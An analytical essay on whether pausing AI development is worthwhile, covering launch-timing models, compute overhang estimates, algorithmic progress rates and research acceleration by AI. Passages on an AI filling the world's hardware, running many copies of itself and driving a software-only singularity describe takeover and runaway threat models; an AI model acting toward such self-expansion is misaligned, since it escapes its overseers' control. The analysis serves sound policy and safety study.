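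Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily reduce risk fast enough to justify waiting for a few years, though perhaps not for decades. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year's reduction is 2 percentage points, at least twice what he requires. His figures also give a reason not to hold AI back until somebody proves it safe. Once another year of research removes less than 0.1 percentage points of risk, waiting is more dangerous than launching, even for someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival.

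*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (D. Binder, 2021) gives a similar rule. As Bostrom summarises it, the model weighs a background risk that builds up every year against the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. The best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the yearly background risk. Suppose a launch has an 80% chance of going well, and other catastrophes threaten civilisation at a rate of 0.1% a year. Waiting is then worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of a good launch by more than 0.08 percentage points a year.

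These estimates assume a perfectly coordinated slowdown with no side effects, so any rebound has to be subtracted from the reduction in risk. If a year's delay lets researchers lower the risk by 2 points but the rebound adds 1.7 back, the net gain is 0.3 points. That is enough to justify the delay for civilisation's sake, but probably not for the sake of people now alive.

Leaving out future generations matters a great deal. Carlsmith calls it "a morally glaring omission" when the risk is to humanity's whole future. One commenter on Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculated how long the wait would be if people now alive gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk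 of extinction at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. So even on Bostrom's own assumptions, a long wait reduces the life expectancy of people now alive fairly little compared with how much safer it makes the launch.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that Bostrom's formulas misrepresent even people now alive, because they count only the length and quality of each person's own life. Many people also want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as a complete ethics, and that he had discussed people's concern for their families. He thinks this concern may roughly cancel out, because people who want to wait longer for their children's sake may want to wait less for their parents'. This argument doesn't address people's wish for the world not to end, which Bostrom left for a possible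 later analysis.

Waiting would also do less harm if there were other ways of extending life. Bostrom considers an extreme case in which the death rate falls to its post-launch level as soon as AGI exists, before anyone launches it. In the five-year scenario with a starting risk of 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years. He says such a medical breakthrough could delay the best launch date considerably, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is. A commenter thought this was a glaring gap, given how many possible rates of safety progress Bostrom considers. Bostrom answered that longevity research has been slow so far but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

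Delay also harms some people more than others. The old and the sick are the most likely to die waiting, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait much longer. Bostrom therefore argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off favours an earlier launch.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Economists have studied the related question of how fast society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, some sectors that have switched can't switch back, and the harm they do grows with the technology's power.

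Nobody knows at first whether there will be a disaster. If there will be one, it has a fixed chance of arriving each year, so every quiet year makes people more confident that it isn't coming. Let μ be the probability they give to a disaster and λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive. As long as nothing goes wrong,

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a sector should switch to a new technology once the extra output outweighs the expected damage from being stuck with it. The least dangerous sectors switch first, and adoption speeds up as confidence in the technology's safety grows. In their example, people initially see a 20% chance of a disaster that would take 20 years on average to arrive, and half the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, full adoption should take about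 40 years. At 3.8% a year, it should take almost 60.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly, because its potential damage also grows faster and a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. Bostrom finds instead that a better life after the launch is a reason to hurry, because in his calculations people who die before the launch never receive the benefits. Acemoglu and Lensman's representative household never dies, so delay only postpones its gains.

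The long adoption times also depend on a slow start. In the example, the new technology is no more productive than the old one at first, and it later adds at most 1.8 percentage points to annual growth. If an AI system were much better from the first day, waiting would mean giving up larger benefits.

The assumption that matters most for slowing AI is that people learn at the same speed however little they use the technology. In the example, 20 years without a disaster lower the 20% belief to about 8%, and 40 years lower it to about 3%, even if nobody has adopted the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption mostly for simplicity, but they also argue that people can gradually recognise many kinds of misuse before a technology is in full use.

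Suppose instead that harms appear only in proportion to use. If no sector adopts the technology, people will still put the probability of a disaster at 20% a century later. If a tenth of the sectors adopt it, 20 uneventful years lower that estimate only to about 18%, and reaching 8% takes 200 years. Waiting without any adoption then delays the benefits and teaches people nothing about the risk, so society should either give up the technology or start using it somewhere. The best place to start is where a disaster would do the least damage and people can easily switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption might help people learn, but leave such experiments to future research.

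Whether a slow rollout makes sense therefore depends on whether people learn more as time passes or as they use the technology. With AI, they learn in both ways. OpenAI had not released its models to the public when it found the message board they had been using, and researchers can study deception in systems that no customer has used. But some harms, such as a chatbot's effects on schoolchildren over several years, are hard to discover before people use the product.

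Researchers may be able to learn about some harms only through use, but this argument for early use works best for AI systems too weak to do irreversible harm, such as a chatbot that a school can stop using if it turns out to be bad. It doesn't justify using the most powerful systems early, because nobody could correct a mistake that killed everyone. The argument also concerns how widely people use AI, not how fast developers improve it, so a government could hold back new capabilities while letting hospitals and schools learn from the systems they already have.

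### What the formulas leave out

Bostrom assumes in his formulas that a single planner can set the launch date, but he lists more than a dozen ways real attempts to pause could go wrong. He shares Belrose's worries about laxer countries and tyranny. Regulators might also demand paperwork that does nothing for safety, development might shift to military projects exempt from the pause, and governments might cheat on an agreement or accuse each other of cheating. A temporary pause could also become permanent, so nobody would ever get the benefits.

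Some kinds of pause carry fewer of these risks. Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading company pausing while it is still ahead, since that needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium could last longer but might turn into bureaucracy or push work into the military. An international ban with good inspections could prevent some of these problems, but he thinks it would be more likely to become permanent. He also suggests a limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

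He also warns of an overhang, in which AI progress rebounds after the pause and people have missed the chance to get used to weaker AI. In the extreme case, the pause lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, and nobody can control who builds it.

A commenter replied that all this describes a failed pause, because a successful one would also stop progress in chips and algorithms and would last until there was a consensus that continuing was safe. That policy is far more demanding than a limit on large training runs.

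Bostrom doesn't estimate the size of the overhang or include it in his calculations, but his formula can be used to work out how large its effect would have to be to cancel the benefit of a delay. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, a five-year delay lowers a 20% risk to 11.8%. The overhang would cancel that gain if it made the eventual launch about 70% more likely to end in catastrophe. Whether that is plausible depends partly on how many unused chips would build up in five years.

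## How much unused computing power would a pause build up?

If the world's supply of AI chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year through a five-year pause, developers would finish the pause with about 98 times the compute they had at the start. If methods did not improve during the pause, the extra chips would make up for less than two of the five lost years, because better methods have probably contributed more to progress than extra chips have. The buildup would be smaller if companies bought fewer chips during the pause, and larger if developers took over chips that other people use now.

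### How a backlog forms

Suppose a rule freezes the largest training runs at their present size for three years, while chipmakers keep improving their chips and companies keep installing them. A developer whose compute grows 2.5-fold a year has 15.6 times as much after three years. During the pause, it can use the new chips to serve customers or run small experiments. When the rule lapses, it can start a training run 15.6 times as large as any it has done and finish the model some months later.

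Without the rule, the developer would have had the same chips and better methods. If methods become six times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 2.5 × 6 = 15-fold a year, or 3,375-fold in three years. A factor of 15.6 equals just over one year of that progress. The developer therefore gets back about one of the three lost years almost at once, but still has to work through the other two.

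More generally, let compute grow by a factor C each year and the efficiency of methods by a factor A. If methods stand still during a pause of P years, the chips that build up are worth

P × ln C / ln(CA)

years of normal progress. With C = 2.5 and A = 6, that is 0.34P, or about four months for each year of pause. If methods kept improving at full speed, as they might under a rule that limits only the largest runs, and developers could apply them all at once, the backlog would be worth the whole of P.

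A backlog of chips alone does not necessarily make a pause harmful. If dangerous AI is six years of development away, the backlog from a three-year pause shortens that only to five years once the pause ends. Researchers then end up knowing less about safety than they would have without the pause only if they learn less than a third as much in a paused year as in a normal one.

### Conditions for catching up

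The calculation assumes that a developer could immediately make good use of 15.6 times as much compute. Zach Stein-Perlman treats this as an open question in his AI Impacts essay on overhangs. He describes two limiting cases. Full catch-up is more plausible if developers can efficiently turn large sums of money into training compute and if capability depends on that compute alone. Resumption at the old rate is more plausible if training runs much larger than any past one add almost no benefit until developers have scaled up to them gradually.

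As one test, he asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained with the same compute in 2018 would have been. If methods improved sixfold a year over the next five years, the 2018 model would have had less than 1/7,000 of GPT-4's effective compute. With only threefold yearly improvement, it would have had 1/243. A developer with GPT-4's chips in 2018 would still have been far from building GPT-4, so chips alone don't seem to be enough for a full catch-up.

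Stein-Perlman also asks what would stop a leading developer from doing a run of 10²⁸ FLOP immediately. At the end of 2025, a shortage of chips would have been one obstacle. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI then had the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, which researchers use as a unit of computing power. At 30% of peak speed, all those chips together would have taken about seven and a half months to finish the run, leaving none for customers or experiments.

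However, developers don't always put their chips into the largest possible run. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic released figures on its models' training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by its chief science officer. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), most of the company's frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning. Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the strongest models may have used more. Anthropic probably had at least a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough to do about 15 times 10²⁶ FLOP of training in two months. It could have trained much larger models without a pause to save up chips, but it evidently had better uses for most of its compute.

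Developers use some of their chips for experiments, which lead to better methods only after months of work. If quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research, as Gan assumes, then a developer that comes out of a one-year pause with 2.5 times as many chips would do research about 1.6 times as fast as before. Part of the rebound would then come as faster progress instead of a sudden jump, which would give safety researchers more time with each new model.

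A paused developer would also miss some of the ways AI progress speeds up further progress. Stein-Perlman lists revenue, investment, better research tools, new data and the ability to attract talented staff. He thinks these effects make full catch-up even less realistic. Progress can also slow later progress when a frightening new capability leads to regulation, but he expects the speedup to be larger on balance.

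A limit on training could end suddenly by expiring on a fixed date or lapsing when some condition is met. A government could also repeal it after a rival country's breakthrough, or a court could strike it down. Developers could also evade it. Evasion is easier when dangerous models need little compute, because inspectors can find a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP much more easily than one of 10²⁰. For this reason, backslashN thought Anthropic's figures were bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips.

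### Checking the growth rates

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives the same growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, but for the total computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter. A single company's compute can grow faster. OpenAI's roughly quadrupled each year, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 400,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. The compute used in training runs has grown fastest, by about fivefold a year since 2020, because developers have used more chips at once, bought better chips and trained for longer.

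More recent figures show no clear slowdown at the leading companies. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The amount of capacity added worldwide each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023, but has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That growth may have slowed further, but Epoch AI doesn't find the evidence statistically significant and suggests that any slowdown could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

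How fast methods improve is much less certain. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* is about how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. That may be faster than methods improve at the frontier. A participant in the discussion thought 60× was too high but 3× was too low. The table shows how many months of normal progress a year's backlog of chips would be worth at different rates.

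| Yearly growth in compute | What has grown at about this rate | Methods improve 3× a year | Methods improve 6× a year | Methods improve 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | Chips sold worldwide each quarter | 5.5 months | 4.1 months | 2.2 months |
| 3× | The world's stock in 2025 | 6.0 months | 4.6 months | 2.5 months |
| 4× | OpenAI's stock in 2024 and 2025 | 6.7 months | 5.2 months | 3.0 months |
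| 5× | Frontier training runs since 2020 | 7.1 months | 5.7 months | 3.4 months |

The answer ranges from about two to seven months. Doubling the growth rate of compute from 2.5 to 5 adds less than two months in any column. When methods improve faster, the chips matter less because they account for a smaller part of normal progress. A pause that let work on methods continue would also build up a much larger backlog of ideas in that case.

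Each row assumes that training runs would normally have grown as fast as the supply of chips. If training runs would instead have grown fivefold a year while the chip supply grew only 2.5-fold, and methods improved sixfold, a year's backlog would be worth ln 2.5 / ln 30 of a year, or 3.2 months. Training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips forever, so this gap should eventually close.

The formula also treats chips and methods as independent, which they aren't. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which investment in compute also leads to better methods. If that is right, the chips installed during a pause would help researchers improve methods unless the rules also restricted experiments. A pause that made companies buy fewer chips would slow both the buildup of chips and the improvement of methods.

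Raw computing power may also understate what the chips could do if developers used them to run AI agents. Running agents depends heavily on the chips' memory and how fast they exchange data, as well as how much arithmetic they can do. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by a measure that includes these factors, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. A developer that used its backlog to run AI researchers could therefore gain more than the table suggests.

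### What would keep the backlog small

Companies would probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them to train stronger models. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly 13 million of them that year. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more computing power each year since 2023. If that continued and buyers held their annual spending at the 2025 level, the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 14-fold in five years instead of 98-fold, ignoring chips that wear out.

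With normal progress at 15-fold a year, a 14-fold backlog equals about one year of progress instead of 1.7. If buyers halved their spending, the stock would still grow more than sevenfold, which equals about nine months of progress. Halving spending therefore removes only about three months, because a full year of normal progress multiplies effective compute by 15.

Building takes time, which affects short and long pauses differently. Epoch AI estimated these delays between planning and use:

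| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Significantly upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

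Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the time needed to build it. Some companies build much faster. xAI, for example, completed its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. But if chipmakers cancelled new factories during a long pause, developers would have to wait years for those factories afterwards, and could immediately use only the chips already in place.

During a short pause, the same delays would instead keep the backlog growing. A very large data centre takes about two years to build, so most of those due to open during a one-year pause would already be under construction when it began. Their owners would have little reason to abandon them, especially if they expected the pause to end on time. A one-year pause might therefore build up nearly the full backlog shown in the table of growth rates, while a five-year pause would probably build up less than five times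 as much.

Cautious investors could also slow the growth of compute, whether or not there is a pause. Epoch AI expected them to increase spending in steps and wait to see what each step earned, which takes longer as projects grow. It calculated that this could delay the first trillion-dollar cluster of chips from about 2030 to about 2035. That analysis put the growth in OpenAI's compute at 2.2-fold a year, based on the company's spending. Later estimates of threefold and fourfold growth suggest that the expected slowdown has not yet reached the leading companies.

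Chips are now scarce, too. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argues that the AI boom began with a lot of spare manufacturing capacity. Before ChatGPT, factories made almost 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and could switch to making AI chips. That has helped the world's AI computing capacity grow about a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022. Much of the spare capacity is now gone. One analyst quoted in the essay expected AI to take most of the world's production of working memory in 2026 and 69% of it in 2027. Rents have risen sharply even for four-year-old H100s.

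The shortage makes it harder for a developer to obtain many extra chips when a pause ends, but it also means that companies would have a use for new chips during the pause. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the largest cloud companies were on course to spend nearly $700 billion on data centres and equipment in 2026, and even that would not meet demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the supply of tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. If demand for existing models is that strong, a ban on larger training runs would not stop companies from installing chips. Most of the chips added during the pause would be busy running existing models, and developers could later switch them to training.

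Even with enough chips, developers would lack the experience gained from successively larger runs. Epoch AI notes that developers want to see how well a method works at one scale before paying for a much bigger run. Stein-Perlman adds that some improvements become possible, or worth using, only at a larger scale. A developer that had spent three years at one scale would have to find those improvements after the pause. If it skipped the intermediate runs, it would risk wasting a very expensive large one.

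### What would make the backlog larger

At the end of 2025, the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier labs within Google and Meta) probably had less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI had 10% to 15%. Google owned about a quarter, but its frontier lab shared this with cloud customers and other Google products. Meta used many of its chips to choose what people see on Instagram and its other services.

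A developer with enough money can take over some of this compute quickly, without waiting for new chips to be made. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

The leading companies' share of the world's compute is already growing. Epoch AI gives an example in which the top two start with 20% and grow a third faster than the total, reaching 40% in about two and a half years and 80% within five. If a five-year pause held them at 20%, they could still quadruple their share when it ended. At 15-fold yearly progress, quadrupling their share would add another six months of progress, on top of the gain from growth in the world's stock of compute. They probably couldn't expand that much immediately, since other users would have contracts for the chips.

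Developers can also move their own chips from serving customers to training. Epoch AI thought that by giving training a larger share, labs could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for one or two years after growth in their total compute slowed. If a company that uses a tenth of its chips for its largest training run used half instead, the run could be five times as large, a gain equal to about seven months of normal progress. The company would lose customers and revenue, so it would be more likely to do this in a race than in ordinary competition.

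Even without a pause, companies would have chips serving existing models that they could switch to training, so only part of this reserve counts as an effect of slowing AI. A pause adds to the reserve if it leads companies to build large businesses serving existing models and they later use those chips for training. It adds nothing if a company would have made the same switch anyway.

### Using compute up early

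If unused chips make progress more abrupt, one response is to use them as soon as possible. Altman made this argument in 2023 as part of his case for reaching AGI early, while there would be little spare hardware to speed up the takeoff.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think an AI that fills much of the world's hardware could still discover better algorithms and chip designs that would make room for a thousand faster AIs. A data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb, which suggests that AI could become much more efficient. They add that the chips used to train an AI could afterwards run many copies of it.

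Their other objection is that nobody knows how to make AI care about what its developers want, and building stronger models sooner doesn't solve that problem. This is a reason to reject OpenAI's strategy even if it would produce a slower takeoff. They also point out that Altman went on to build far more computing hardware, even though his argument relied on hardware being scarce when AGI arrives. This shows that OpenAI did not consistently act on the argument, but not that the argument was wrong.

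Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, made a more moderate argument in 2023, in reply to *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a post from the AI company Conjecture that criticised his views on overhangs. He thought it very plausible that making AI look a year more advanced now would bring the end forward by only half a year. Investors would still need time to increase their spending, as would chips to improve, people to train for the field, and companies to build products.

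On this view, speeding up AI by a year loses a year of preparation now and returns half a year later. If a later year is worth v times as much as a year now, the net effect is

−1 + 0.5v

and the speed-up breaks even at v = 2. The same calculation applies in reverse to slowing down, which would gain a year now and lose half a year later. If only a third of the time came back, as the backlog of chips alone suggests, a later year would have to be worth three times as much before slowing down did harm.

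In 2023, Christiano didn't think this made faster progress desirable. He guessed that speeding up AI had probably gone from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3, and that the overhang only reduced the harm. He said he might change his mind if it turned out that really good safety work began only once researchers had systems in which they could study the risks. His figure of half a year was a judgement.

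A researcher at AI Impacts replied with preliminary evidence against Christiano's view. If progress follows a trend that depends only on time, a large advance should be followed by slower progress until the trend catches up. If advances simply add to one another, a large one makes later ones arrive sooner. In data on AI and other technologies, large advances seemed to have no effect on the later rate of progress, which suggests that a year gained now might never be offset by slower progress later. The researcher still thought Christiano was probably right, because there was little data and nobody had analysed it rigorously.

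Conjecture objected that using up an overhang requires finding new capabilities, which brings dangerous AI closer. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, which gets better answers from a model by having it reason in steps. Conjecture wrote that a small circle around the game *AI Dungeon* knew of the technique for a few years before it spread, and that this delay greatly slowed progress. Christiano doubted that the delay had any real effect, since the technique became popular at about the time models became strong enough to benefit from it.

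A commenter on the post gave two conditions under which using up an overhang early would clearly be good. It must be almost certain that someone would use it up eventually, and using it up early must not attract extra investment or lead to further discoveries. Real advances in AI rarely meet the second condition. ChatGPT, for example, led to a surge of spending on chips.

Lukas Gloor's objection, in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance* (2023), concerns how much compute dangerous AI will need. Gloor divides the growth of training runs into two phases. During the ramp-up, developers spend more and more on each run. Once they reach the most they are willing to spend, runs grow mainly because chips get cheaper. Using up compute early helps only if dangerous AI arrives after the ramp-up, when developers have no large reserve of money left to spend. If it arrives during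 the ramp-up, faster progress mostly makes the danger arrive sooner, and developers can still scale up a lot afterwards.

Someone could accept this and still favour speed, hoping to do much better in the scenarios where dangerous AI comes late. Gloor finds that unconvincing because slowing down too late could be irreversible, while slowing down too early might still turn out fine.

The ramp-up was still under way in 2026, but it can't continue at this rate for long. Epoch AI estimates that yearly spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, total spending would have to more than double every year for their compute to keep growing fourfold a year. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth, and it expects the leading developers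 to reach this limit within a few years. Anyone who thinks AI could become dangerous before then has little reason to use up compute early.

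## Would algorithms keep improving during a pause?

If a pause stopped only the largest training runs, developers would probably keep finding better methods. At recent rates, those methods would add about twice as much to a rebound after the pause as the unused chips would. A pause that also cut the compute available for research would greatly slow this progress, unless AI systems can do most of the research themselves.

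Methods are also much harder to police than chips. A better training method may fit in a few pages of code, which a company can keep until the pause ends.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers can't measure the quality of a method directly, so they infer it from how much compute a model needed to reach a given capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first placed 179 models on one capability scale, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

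C = k ln F + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is its training compute in FLOP, k is how strongly capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. When b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

The team estimated k by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods and data. The average across three generations of Llama models was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so efficiency rose by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

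That figure is very uncertain. Taken separately, the three generations give yearly gains of fivefold, fourfold and twentyfold, with margins of error that run from no gain to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues trust the twentyfold figure least, because they could not explain why extra compute seemed to help Llama 3.1 so little.

On the same scale, frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better methods alone would have added about 0.3 units a year. A rule that froze the size of training runs but didn't restrict methods would therefore let capability grow at a little over half its usual speed, though the estimate is uncertain and could be anywhere from a fifth to nine-tenths.

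Some other estimates are lower. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain a year. Whitfill and colleagues put the gain at 3.5-fold. Even these rates are fast by the standards of computing, where better algorithms often provide a gain equivalent to doubling compute every one to two years.

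Sam McCandlish, a founder of Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that much of the latest rise in AI capability came from better algorithms, as the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). A cap on training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP would have allowed most of the Claude models released that year.

### Matching a paused leader

Carlsmith uses the eight-month figure to work out how soon a developer with few chips could match a leader that has paused. If the smaller developer has a share s of the leader's compute, and methods become A times as efficient each year, it catches up after

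ln(1/s) / ln A

years. With a tenth of the compute, it needs methods ten times as efficient. That takes 3.3 halvings of eight months each, or a little over two years. The table repeats the calculation for faster rates.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the rate comes from | Time to catch up with 10% of the compute | Time to catch up with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8× | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
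| 3.5× | Whitfill and colleagues | 1.8 years | 3.7 years |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, best guess | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 20× | Ho and colleagues, Llama 3.1 only | 9 months | 1.5 years |

If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a hundredfold advantage in chips keeps a paused leader ahead for less than three years. The leader presumably stopped at a level that people considered safe enough, so the danger comes if the smaller developer continues past that level, not when it first catches up. It would reach dangerous capabilities sooner if the leader had paused just below them.

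Any fixed limit on training runs becomes weaker each year as algorithms improve. If they improve sixfold a year, then in three years a run of about 5 × 10²³ FLOP will achieve what takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors must either monitor more compute over time or monitor a large amount from the start.

The calculation assumes that the smaller developer starts with methods as good as the leader's and can improve them as fast with few chips as the whole field did with many. Carlsmith expects slower progress if a pause leaves far fewer people working on capabilities, with far less compute for experiments, although AI researchers could speed it up. He still thinks a large group of countries could prevent dangerous systems for at least a few years by controlling compute, if the limits tighten as methods improve.

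### How much research depends on compute

Researchers test new methods by training models with them, usually small ones. If they need ever more of these experiments to keep finding improvements, then freezing their compute will slow them down. Whitfill and colleagues describe this with a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of methods, and E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much additional experiments help, and β sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. When E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast. Halving the growth rate of E therefore eventually halves the growth rate of A.

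The paper combines this with a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. Both time horizons and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute therefore also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

To test part of this, the team looked at two model families, Llama 3.1 and the Chinese Qwen 2.5. Each includes several sizes of model trained by the same methods. The theory predicts that a tenfold increase in training compute should multiply the time horizon by the same factor in both families. A single slope fitted both fairly well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, accounting for 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks.

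The test supports only half of the argument. It shows how capability rises with training compute when methods stay the same, but it doesn't test the equation's assumption that methods stop improving without more compute. The test also covered only two model families, and the gains seemed to level off slightly in the largest models.

If the equation is right, even a modest slowdown in compute growth would delay AI capabilities by years. The team applied it to OpenAI's own projections, in which the company's compute grows more slowly from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that succeeds at them 80% of the time is delayed by seven years.

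A pause could go further and stop the growth of research compute altogether. Suppose that methods are improving sixfold a year when it begins, and that λ and β are both 0.5. Quadrupling the compute for experiments then doubles the speed of research, as Gan also assumes, and once methods are four times as efficient, each further percentage gain takes twice as long. These are illustrative values, but they roughly fit a period in which compute and methods improved at similar rates. With E fixed, the equation gives

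A = (1 + 0.9t)²

after t years, where A starts at 1. The table compares this with normal growth and with a deep cut.

| Compute for research during the pause | Gain in efficiency after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows as before | 6× | 216× | 7,776× |
| Stays at its starting level | 3.6× | 14× | 30× |
| Falls to a tenth | 1.6× | 3.4× | 5.8× |

Freezing research compute slows algorithmic progress only a little in the first year but a great deal by the fifth. Carlsmith calculates that a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in 1.3 years. If that developer had to do all its own research, it would need 7.6 years. It could still catch up in 1.3 years if the paused leaders kept discovering methods at the old rate and those methods leaked or were published. So leaders that stop large training runs but continue their research may be helping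 the developers they most fear to catch up.

### Methods that work only at scale

Some methods help little, or even do harm, in small training runs but become valuable in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented figures for mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of a model for each piece of text. The design might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

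Methods that work better at larger scale would make it harder for a small developer to catch up, because it would gain less from them. They would also make research harder during a ban on large training runs, since researchers might discard an idea that failed in a small experiment but would have worked in a larger one. But a developer that kept such ideas could benefit more from them after the pause, once it had enough chips to use them at larger scale.

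Davidson thinks this changes estimates of algorithmic progress only slightly. Companies probably compare each new model with what last year's methods could have done, and training runs don't grow enormously in a year. In his example, a company triples its training compute, and its new methods appear to be 3.3 times as efficient as the old ones. They would still be 2.5 times as efficient if tested at last year's scale.

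That is reassuring for estimating how fast a leading company would progress if its training runs stayed at their present size. It is less useful for estimating the progress of a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute. Ho and colleagues had too little data to check whether methods improve faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, so their sixfold rate may not apply to small developers.

### Improvements outside the model

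Developers can also make AI more useful without further training. They can write better scaffolding, the ordinary software that lets a model search files, run programs, refer back to earlier work and divide a job among several copies of itself. They can give the model clearer instructions or build tools that check its answers.

Checking answers can make a large difference by itself. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem half the time, and a program can tell a right answer from a wrong one. If the model's attempts are independent, it succeeds 75% of the time with two tries and 94% with four. The extra tries take more compute to run the model but none to train it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists compute used after training as a way to get better output.

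The gains from better scaffolding have limits, however. A model that can never solve a problem gains nothing from trying again, and many valuable tasks have no reliable way to check the answer. Developers also need some compute to find out which scaffolding works. The gains may shrink once they have made the obvious improvements, and some of the most ambitious designs, such as large teams of agents, may need stronger models to work well.

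A cap on training runs or a limit on laboratory research would do little to stop work on scaffolding, because any programmer with access to a model can do it. But this work would also add little to a rebound after the pause. Customers would use better scaffolding as soon as it appeared, so AI systems would become gradually more capable during the pause, and little of the improvement would be left to take effect when it ended.

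### AI that does the research

Whitfill's main equation has no term for researchers. It assumes that compute limits progress and that extra labour, human or artificial, would not help. The authors acknowledge that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep improving their own software at an accelerating rate without more chips. If AI can do much of the research, the gains shown in the table for frozen compute may be far too low.

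The best evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. It also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

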